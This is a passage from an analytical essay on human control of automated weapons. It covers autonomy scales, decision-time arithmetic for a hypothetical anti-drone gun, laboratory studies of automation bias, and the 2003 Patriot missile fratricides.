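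### Annett and Giordano's table

Two researchers at the US National Defense University have proposed a scale that also covers AI used for analysis and planning. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, give each level a human role, a risk and a form of engagement that they consider necessary. In simplified wording:

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | Required engagement |
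|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive AI | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the output | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory AI | Ranks options, makes predictions and shapes plans | Keeps primary authority but relies on the AI | Fewer options considered, and bias at an early stage | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
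| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring, with machine action coming to seem normal | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and acts by itself within defined missions | Exercises authority earlier, in design and authorization | Responsibility spread across many people | Ethical limits and accountability built into the system |
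| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Has strategic oversight, but not at the moment of action | Escalation, unclear responsibility and confused command | Institutional control, validation before use and limits in doctrine |

Matching each level of autonomy to a human role restores the description of the human's job that the familiar version of the 1978 scale lost. In the first part of the essay, Annett and Giordano also describe a problem that begins well before a machine can fire, when a system that filters and ranks information shapes a decision before the human sees it. An operator with full authority to choose among three options may not know that the software discarded a better one.

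The table is a proposal without test data. The paper does not show that compulsory reviews keep a supervisor alert, or that operators can question a model's logic during combat. It also recommends that commanders adjust the level to the mission, with human checkpoints when the risk of escalation is high and a log of decisions for later examination. These measures are sensible to test, but checkpoints take time, and the paper says faster operations leave less of it.

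Levels 4 and 5 include little about the operator. The human engagement they require is mostly work for designers, lawyers and senior commanders, such as validating a system before deployment, which someone at a console cannot do. The depot gun with a veto is also hard to classify. It selects and attacks targets by itself within a defined mission, as at level 4, but its operator can intervene, as at level 3. Because the table has no separate entry for a veto, it is less precise than Sharkey's scale about the decision to fire.

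### A time budget for the depot gun

None of these scales specifies how many seconds the operator has to decide, but this can be estimated for the depot gun. Suppose its radar detects an attacking drone at 2,000 metres, the drone approaches at 40 metres per second, and the gun must engage it by 600 metres. The drone covers the 1,400 metres in between in 35 seconds. If classifying it and aiming take 13 seconds, the operator has 22 seconds to decide.

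That is enough for a quick look at the camera picture and the flight schedule. If four drones arrive together and the gun can classify and aim at all four within the same 13 seconds, the operator has 5.5 seconds for each.

In general, the time per drone is

((*D* − *E*) / *v* − *m*) / *n*

where *D* is the detection distance, *E* the distance by which the gun must engage, *v* the drone's speed, *m* the time the machine needs and *n* the number of drones. Changing the inputs has large effects:

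| Detection distance | Drone speed | Total time | Time to decide | Per drone, for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 40 m/s | 35 s | 22 s | 5.5 s |
| 3,000 m | 40 m/s | 60 s | 47 s | about 12 s |
| 2,000 m | 80 m/s | 17.5 s | 4.5 s | about 1 s |

Doubling the drones' speed cuts the decision time by about 80 per cent because the machine still takes 13 seconds. Detecting the drones a kilometre earlier more than doubles the decision time. Better radar might therefore improve human control more than a better approval screen would.

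Suppose the operator needs 8 seconds to check a drone properly. In the original case, the operator has time for two full checks in 22 seconds, so two of the four drones go without one. Suppose also that one of the four is a friendly drone mislabeled "hostile", that the operator picks which two to check at random, and that every full check gives the right answer.

Neither setting gives the operator time to check every drone. If the gun waits for approval, the two unchecked drones fly on. On average, 1.5 of the three attackers get through, but the friendly drone is safe. If the gun fires unless the operator vetoes it, it engages all three attackers, but there is a one-in-two chance that it also shoots at the friendly drone.

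In practice, an operator who sees four boxes closing in on a fuel depot may approve all four after a glance. Every shot then has formal human approval, although the operator has checked none of the targets properly. Approving them together could still be reasonable if the drones are in tight formation and coming from enemy territory, because the operator can treat them as one group and spend the whole 22 seconds on it. It would be reckless if friendly drones were returning from the same direction.

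The gun previously had a fixed veto window of ten seconds. If four windows open at once, the operator has 2.5 seconds per drone, and 12 of the 22 available seconds go unused. Letting the windows run until the last safe moment would give the operator all 22 seconds, but might leave no time for a second burst if the first misses.

Real crews face similar limits. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and the operator has little time to authorise an engagement. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said this limited involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power* (Visser, 2026) describes Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, an anti-drone gun that finds and tracks targets and calculates how to hit them. It has shot down Shahed attack drones.

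### What the loop label hides

The term "in the loop" covers both the operator who approves four drones at a glance and an operator who spends ten minutes on a single target. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of vagueness in *Humanwashing*, which discusses AI decision systems in general rather than weapons in particular. They use "humanwashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing", to mean using the presence of a human to make a system look safe without explaining what that human can do.

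Part of their objection is that "loop" has two meanings. In a control loop, instructions go back to the machinery. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. A claim that a human is in the loop can therefore suggest control when the person only receives information.

Wilson and colleagues also challenge the assumption that adding a human improves the result. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the humans and improved it where the AI was not. If that pattern held for weapons, adding a hurried human check to a very accurate classifier could make the results worse, although the check might still matter for legal or moral reasons.

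They would examine who is involved and where, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect, instead of asking whether there is a human in the loop. If the depot gun required approval but repeated a refused request every two seconds until somebody gave in, its operator would be in the loop but have no useful power to refuse.

Poor design can also lead people to make errors even when they have all the formal authority they need. Describing them as in the loop does not show whether the design is poor. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. DiNapoli writes that steering control had moved to another station on the bridge without the crew realising. The Navy first blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made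 their errors more likely.

The vagueness also affects policy. The Providence article describes defence officials repeatedly assuring audiences that US policy always keeps a human in the loop, when there is no such general policy. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop concept to evaluate AI, but accepts that it may be useful for describing an isolated decision.

For a single decision, such as whether to fire a burst at a particular drone, the label does establish what happens if nobody responds. A commander can use this immediately, for example by forbidding the crew to leave the console while the veto setting is active and friendly drones are flying.

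The autonomy label is less reliable as a description of how the gun behaves in use. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, notes that designers can specify a level, but the system may operate above or below it, and observers in the field have no way to measure this. The depot gun's manual could at least state what the crew should expect, for example: "The operator is on the loop for each burst, sees the camera picture and label, and can stop the burst with a veto. The operator has 22 seconds to decide for one drone at 40 metres per second, or 5.5 seconds each for four."

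## Laboratory tests, including pilots and simulated weapon release

The depot gun's designers can calculate how many seconds an operator will have. Researchers study how well people use such limited time by putting them at a simulator, varying how much of the task the computer does, and comparing the results.

### Pilots and weapon release

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied the decision to release a weapon. Twelve civilian pilots flew a simulator built into the body of an agricultural aircraft. Their experience ranged from just under 100 flying hours to 5,500.

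Each pilot had to follow a path drawn on the display, watch five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and search the ground for targets, all at once. A target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape needed a different weapon. The pilots always did the flying and monitoring themselves, and in the manual trials they also did all the targeting. With partial automation, the computer found the target, identified it and selected a weapon, and the pilot checked the choice and fired. With full automation, the computer fired too, but the pilots still had to watch because they knew Hancock would ask them afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

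The pilots flew most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation, and least accurately when they did everything by hand. (The paper gives an average error of 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones, which contradicts its own text and graph, so the two numbers are probably transposed.) But pilots with partial automation, who kept control of the weapon, responded faster to abnormal readings on the lights and gauges than pilots with full automation, who left the weapon to the computer. Their average response times were 3.28 and 3.81 seconds, and neither differed significantly from the time in the manual trials.

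Hancock had expected full automation to help with both flying and watching the gauges. It did not, possibly because watching a computer fire weapons is itself a job, which may compete more with watching gauges than with flying. Hancock takes the results as support for leaving the final release to the pilot, but they are too mixed to support that, since full automation produced the better flying. Hancock acknowledges that it is hard to say how many milliseconds at the gauges are worth a given error in the flight path. The flight path might matter more close to the ground.

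Hancock also expected full automation to feel more stressful, because the pilots were responsible for something they did not control. The questionnaires showed no difference in workload. But the automated trials lasted six minutes and the manual ones four. Longer tasks tend to feel harder, so the extra time may have hidden a benefit of automation.

Under full automation, the pilots noticed 11 of the computer's 12 wrong weapon choices, but only after the computer had fired. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to almost 40 per cent. The pilots were also expecting to be asked about the weapon, and a target appeared about once a minute, far more often than in a real flight.

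### What people do with wrong advice

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied the effect of computer mistakes directly, in a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, meaning the work between detecting a target and attacking it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the experiment. The screen showed a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it, with one of four kinds of help:

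| Kind of help | What the computer displayed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and similar facts, but no ranking |
| Low decision automation | All the pairings in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The best three pairings |
| High decision automation | The best pairing only |

The researchers also varied the computer's reliability. It was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

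When the advice was right, it made people more accurate, and more specific advice helped more. Decision automation also made them significantly faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of decision automation, but not with plain information. The drop was larger at 80 per cent reliability than at 60 per cent. Complacency would explain this difference, and a more reliable computer can therefore leave people less prepared for its errors.

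Crocoll and Coury found something similar in 1990 with an air defence task. Imperfect advice harmed performance more when it recommended an identification for the target than when it only gave the target's status.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to what the operator still has to do. Operators who receive only information can see the underlying facts and compare the options themselves. If the computer ranks the options for them, they may stop considering any option it left out. The three authors conclude that decision automation should stay at a "moderate" level where lives are at stake, with the operator taking part in the reasoning and making the final decision.

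Their own example does not fit that conclusion well, because even the mildest decision aid did harm. That aid, a complete list in order of priority, is only at level 2 of the 1978 scale. The experiment supports Sharkey's warning against ranking targets, but it gives less support to the firm line between levels 2 and 3, since harm appeared as soon as the computer ranked the options.

THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, also departs from the advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe it as having fairly high automation in acquiring information, analysing it and choosing an action, and low automation only in carrying out the action. The human controls the launch after the computer has done most of the choosing.

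An aid can raise average accuracy and still not be worth using. Suppose an operator gets 80 per cent of decisions right without an aid. With an aid whose advice is right 80 per cent of the time, the operator is correct in 95 per cent of cases when the advice is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong, an average of 84 per cent. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Rovira and colleagues found.

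| In 100 decisions | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases where the advice is right | 16 | 4 |
| 20 cases where the advice is wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

The aid prevents four errors overall but triples the number of errors in the cases that the computer gets wrong. A buyer who looks at the average would approve it, even though it does more harm than good if an error in those cases is more than one and a half times as harmful as an error elsewhere. That is quite possible with weapons, because software is likely to fail on unusual objects, such as an ally's vehicle or a bus parked where only launchers normally stand. Participants in the Rovira experiment saw enemy and friendly units already marked in different colours, so their mistakes were poor pairings, not attacks on their own side.

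### Redirecting missiles in flight

Another experiment led designers to remove a recommendation from a planned weapon system. The US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect after launch, and expected up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, the operator would have to decide quickly which missile to send.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a paper version of the display on 64 engineering undergraduates, after excluding six others who scored badly on a quiz after training. The display was a grid of missiles and targets that showed the time left to decide for each missile that could reach the new target. Each student solved one problem with the grid alone and one with circles added beside the candidate missiles. The circles showed how well each missile suited the target,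 from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The algorithm that scored the fit used flight time, priorities and how long a missile could loiter. For half of the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm could not use and that made the missile with the darkest circle the wrong choice.

The students decided significantly faster with the circles, but were not significantly more accurate overall. Those given a wrong recommendation made significantly more errors than those given a right one. They also took no longer to decide, so there was no sign that the conflict between the briefing and the circles made them stop and think.

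Cummings and Guerlain accept that this does not prove that the circles caused the errors. Students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder. The participants were also students circling answers on paper, not operators under fire. Still, the researchers changed the design in response to the result. In the next prototype, the computer would find all the missiles that could reach the target, a tedious search through fuel levels and warhead types, but would not recommend any of them.

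That division reflects the knowledge each task requires. A computer can check fuel faster than a person can, and the check requires no judgement. The best choice of missile may depend on a report that another target will soon appear, or on a fault in a missile's radio link, which the operator may know about when the computer does not. However, operators decide more slowly without a recommendation. If a launcher is about to drive off, a better decision may come too late, and the experiment did not include that kind of loss.

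### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments like these are small and disagree with one another. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had published with a colleague in 2014. The meta-analysis compared systems by their degree of automation (DOA). More automation was expected to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance when it failed, which they call the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

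The experiments measured many different things, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers could not simply average the scores. They put the versions of each system in order, from least to most automated, and put the results in order too. Then they calculated how well the two orders agreed, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

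*n* is the number of versions, *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated version has the better result, and *D* is the number in which it has the worse result. The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the more automated version has the better result in every pair, and −1 if it has the worse result in every pair.

For example, the depot gun might have three versions. The first labels drones, the second recommends a shot, and the third fires unless the operator vetoes. If the third shoots down the most attackers and the second the fewest, ranking the versions by automation and by attackers shot down gives the same order for two of the three pairs and the opposite order for one. Tau is then (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

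The researchers counted a difference between versions only if it was statistically significant, and treated the rest as ties, which need a slightly different formula. After calculating tau for each experiment, they averaged the values:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 |
| Return-to-manual performance, when people have to take over after it fails | 9 | −0.337 |
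| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload as reported by the participants | 12 | −0.242 |

Routine performance improved with more automation, but performance after a failure got worse. Situation awareness declined, though the decline was barely statistically significant, and it rose in two of the 11 experiments. Reported workload tended to fall, but not significantly, and it rose in two experiments.

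Tau measures how consistently the order of the results follows the order of the systems, so a value of 0.509 does not mean that performance improved by 51 per cent. A slight improvement and a doubling of performance count the same if both differences are significant. The table is therefore evidence that a trade-off exists, but a designer cannot use it to calculate how many more mistakes a particular change will cause.

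### From analysing to choosing

The researchers then looked separately at six experiments in which the less automated version only helped people understand the situation, while the more automated one also recommended or selected an action. The trade-off was much stronger in these experiments, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The suggested reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to use the information, and so remember it better.

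The −0.90 figure calls for some caution because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and both came from teams that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. But the experiments by Rovira and by Crocoll and Coury point in the same direction with a different kind of failure, in which the computer kept running and gave wrong advice. The operator of a targeting system probably faces this problem more often than a complete breakdown.

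A weapon system can label a vehicle as a launcher or recommend attacking it. An operator who receives only the label still has to consider whether to attack, and may notice nearby houses while doing so. If the system recommends an attack, the operator can approve it without doing either.

Both of these operators are in the loop, so a policy that keeps a human in the loop doesn't protect against the effect found in these experiments. There is also a strong incentive to have the system make recommendations, because they save the most time.

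The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by an American scientific committee, gives similar advice for AI. The committee expects AI that helps people understand events to be the most useful and the least likely to make them lose track of what is happening. AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, carries the greatest risk. Intermediate levels keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally don't solve the problem. The committee accepts that AI may have to act alone when time is very short, as in cyber defence, and wants better ways for a supervisor to regain an understanding of events afterwards.

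### Students, professionals and a nuclear simulator

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that the military personnel in one of those four were doing a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was worse in one of the four, no different in two, and better in the fourth. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence of it in complex work.

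Their objection is good, but the lack of evidence for the trade-off in professionals doesn't show that they are immune to it. Of the four experiments, only one, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened when people had to take over. The fourth used airline pilots in a full simulator with a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Cummings and Guerlain report that pilots with the aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. So at least one group of professionals was vulnerable to bad recommendations.

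In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews on realistic procedures in a full simulator of their control room, with varying levels of automation. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They handled failures no worse, and their workload did not fall.

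Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. Their most important criticism was that the fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computer that guided the crews through the procedures worked correctly throughout. There is no reason to expect a working computer to make people worse at finding a broken valve. The equivalent test with the depot gun would be to jam the barrel to learn whether the operator relies too much on the labels.

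They also object to the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare with performance after a failure. It had eight crews in each arrangement of the trials, which may have been too few to detect a real difference. The crews' own ratings of whether the automation left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

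The first criticism seems decisive with regard to the lumberjack effect. The nuclear experiment is still useful because it showed that experts with a reliable assistant can handle an equipment fault at least as well as experts without one. But it did not test what they do when the assistant is wrong. Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that it is an open question whether the effect applies to complex work.

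For now, Jamieson and Skraaning would rather build prototypes and test them with real crews than rely on a general trade-off model that predicts poorly. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argues instead that simplified and extended versions of the model can answer some of the doubts about its value in design. A weapon designer can use both approaches. The model gives the designer enough reason to test the operator with wrong recommendations, and the test can then measure how large the problem is for that weapon and crew.

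Even a full simulator with a trained crew omits much of what operators face in war. Nobody dies if the operator makes a mistake, and no superior officer will ask why an attack got through. Facing either consequence might make an operator more careful, or more willing to follow the computer because that is easier to justify later. Hancock's trials lasted up to six minutes, while an air defence crew may wait through many shifts for one real target. An experimenter also sets the computer's error rate in advance, whereas in war nobody knows the rate, and an enemy who learns what confuses the software can quickly raise it.

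### Soldiers and modern AI

Soldiers sometimes ignore a computer's instructions. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot*, army participants had 20 seconds to respond to each of 54 possible targets. They received instructions from a person or a machine and knew the instructions might be wrong. The less experienced users ignored all the instructions and fired as they saw fit. Participants who took directions from a computer were less accurate and had poorer situation awareness, and participants overall preferred human instructions. Tests must therefore count the good advice operators ignore as well as the bad advice they follow.

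Better explanations may help people tell good advice from bad. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions, and could either accept the plan of a recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time or switch to an alternative. They used the advice more accurately when they could see how the recommender had reached it. Showing the recommender's confidence level did not help. An operator who can see how the recommender allowed for fuel or weather may notice a mistake, but a confidence level gives the operator no reasoning to check.

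The US Air Force has been testing newer AI with its battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons to use against which targets. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports on DASH 2, a two-week experiment in Las Vegas. The AI produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and 30 times more options than teams working without it. A later experiment in the series included Canadian and British partners. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, plans that had taken minutes or tens of minutes by hand now took tens of seconds.

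The evidence on quality is less clear. In a summary of DASH 2 under Henley's title, the Royal Australian Air Force calls the AI's recommendations "comparably accurate", a weaker claim than the one in the title. The War Zone's headline, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, refers to a familiar fault of such systems, which sometimes produce plausible but false output.

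Thirty times more options also makes more work for whoever has to choose. If a team would have thought of three plans, the AI offers 90. At 20 seconds each, reading them all takes half an hour, which would cancel out the time saved in writing them. In practice, the software would have to rank the plans or show only the best few. Rovira and colleagues found that people became much less accurate with both of those aids when the computer was wrong. To measure this effect in battle managers, the Air Force could plant some bad plans near the top of the list and count how many the officers approve.

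## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had to deal with incorrect computer output. Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft, first a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

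A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two people handle engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, the system's task was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The danger to friendly aircraft was therefore that they would be mistaken for missiles.

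### Two modes

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist and lead author of the 2005 primer on supervisory control, worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person authorised it, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle, which Hawley considers reasonable for a nuclear war. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where its rules were too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases reliably.

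The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance against using the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to direct every step of the interception. Despite reported near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war very confident in the system. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in Army guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

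### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a British board of inquiry found.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the system's computer misidentified a descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and showed it on the crew's screen coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the jet met them. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an electronic identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query. The battery queried the jet and got no answer. The crew launched a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator.

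The British board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably better, because the board had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley's figure comes from a passage about ballistic missiles, which are faster than aircraft.

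The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A working encrypted reply would have prevented the launch. The battery could not check the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it did not have the codes loaded, though a power failure might have prevented that reply too. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which refers to this isolation and not to automatic firing.

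The crew had completed their training and followed the rules of engagement. But the training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. However, if the target had been a missile, as its symbol indicated, it would have been heading for their own radar, and waiting would have been dangerous.

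The board wanted much tighter classification criteria, based on the known Iraqi threat. It also faulted the airspace planning. The Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, but that procedure did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. Patriot shot down the F/A-18 while this arrangement was in place.

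In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was controlling the engagement from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

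The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley's 2007 review and the Defense Science Board both describe the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. The 2017 account is more specific and implies a different remedy. If the computer had classified an object that did not exist, and the aircraft was merely nearby, saving the pilot would have required someone to doubt that the object was real, rather than a better method of telling aircraft from missiles.

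An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and doubted the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

### From approving to monitoring

The table places both engagements on the 1978 scale, stage by stage. The levels are approximate.

| Stage | Tornado | F/A-18 |
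|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar detects and tracks the aircraft (7) | Radar produces a false track (7) |
| Analysing it | Computer labels the aircraft an anti-radiation missile (7) | Computer labels the false track a ballistic missile (7) |
| Choosing an action | Crew decides whether to launch (5) | Computer engages unless stopped, once a launcher is ready (6) |
| Carrying it out | Missile flies to the target, but the crew can abort it (6–7) | Same (6–7) |

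The level of automation in the Tornado decision is uncertain. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. CSET also writes that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents, and the Tornado is the remaining candidate because the F/A-18 engagement was automatic. However, Hawley describes the later standby order as a way to keep the system in automatic mode, which suggests that automatic operation was already normal.

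If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did have to approve the launch, their approval added very little. The computer's analysis had in effect settled the decision, and the crew were monitoring the process. The rules let them fire at a track that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the computer had already applied those criteria. The crew could confirm that the symbol was on the screen and that no IFF reply had come. They had little of the outside information they needed to refuse, such as a flight schedule, data from another radar or a call from headquarters.

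In the F/A-18 incident, commanders had added a human step to an automatic process. The system could not fire until someone ordered a launcher brought to ready, so that order worked as an approval to fire. But it sounded like a preparation, and nobody had to examine a particular target before giving it. After the order, the system would fire unless a human intervened within seconds.

Part of the problem was the design of Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley describes as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement. Over about 25 years, the Army had also added automation to cope with new threats, and operators gradually went from controlling engagements to supervising them. Their training, procedures and assignments did not change to match.

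### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With some 60 batteries deployed, radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

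Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only one for every 20,500 sorties, but it was two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent.

The second figure is more useful to an operator deciding whether to believe a hostile symbol on the screen. The type of symbol matters too. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was against the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows why a crew that trusts one kind of warning should not automatically trust another.

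The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and to share information better between air defence systems. Hawley accepts that many ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each interception. He does not oppose automatic operation in such cases.

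### What crews could do and what supervision required

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked in an email how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley's laboratory, and Vane then requested a study. His question was reasonable given what Bainbridge had written about monitoring, but a lack of vigilance does not explain the Tornado shootdown. That crew noticed the symbol and acted on it in time, but had no good way of judging whether it was right.

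Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Hawley reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' trainers were not informed of the problem. After 1991, the Army had also staffed crews with less experienced soldiers and given them less training. The training consisted largely of drills, which crews could perform well without understanding how the computer reached its conclusions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

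*Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) distinguishes routine expertise, which is enough when things are what they appear to be, from adaptive expertise, which crews need when things are not what they appear to be. The Army certified new crews at a standard called Table VIII, which people in the field told Hawley and Mares was really a "learners permit".

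Their explanation of adaptive expertise relies on the psychologist Gary Klein's model of quick decisions. An experienced person notices cues, recognises a pattern from past situations, and recalls an action that worked. They then use their understanding of the system to imagine carrying out the action and judge whether it would succeed. A novice can match a cue to a drilled response but cannot mentally test that response well.

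In the Tornado case, the crew had been drilled to fire when an anti-radiation missile symbol appeared. An expert would have known that the computer based the symbol on a flight profile and a missing IFF reply, and that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could match both while descending towards an air base. That knowledge might have prompted a radio call, but it might also have made no difference, since the battery was poorly connected and had a minute at most to get an answer.

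Hawley and Mares cite an estimate that becoming even an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. A crew member who practised air battles for ten hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would need ten years. The figure is a general rule of thumb, not derived from Patriot crews, so it is a poor basis for setting a training schedule. But it lends plausibility to Hawley's argument that the Army moved people out of these jobs too early.

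In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended to Vane that the Army reconsider the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board's task force had finished its work that June and reached similar conclusions, including that crews should train on confusing scenarios with surprises. This agreement adds some weight to Hawley's diagnosis, as does the early date of the primer's warnings about automation, which Hawley drafted in 1992 but the Army did not publish until 2005.

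By 2017, Hawley had become less optimistic about training and was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. *Patriot Wars* says that reliable supervision of such a system is in many respects unreasonable to expect of people. If that is right, more expert crews will reduce errors but will not make human supervision dependable. Hawley still wanted longer and harder training, crews who accepted that the system could be wrong, and a development process that allowed redesign after trials with users.

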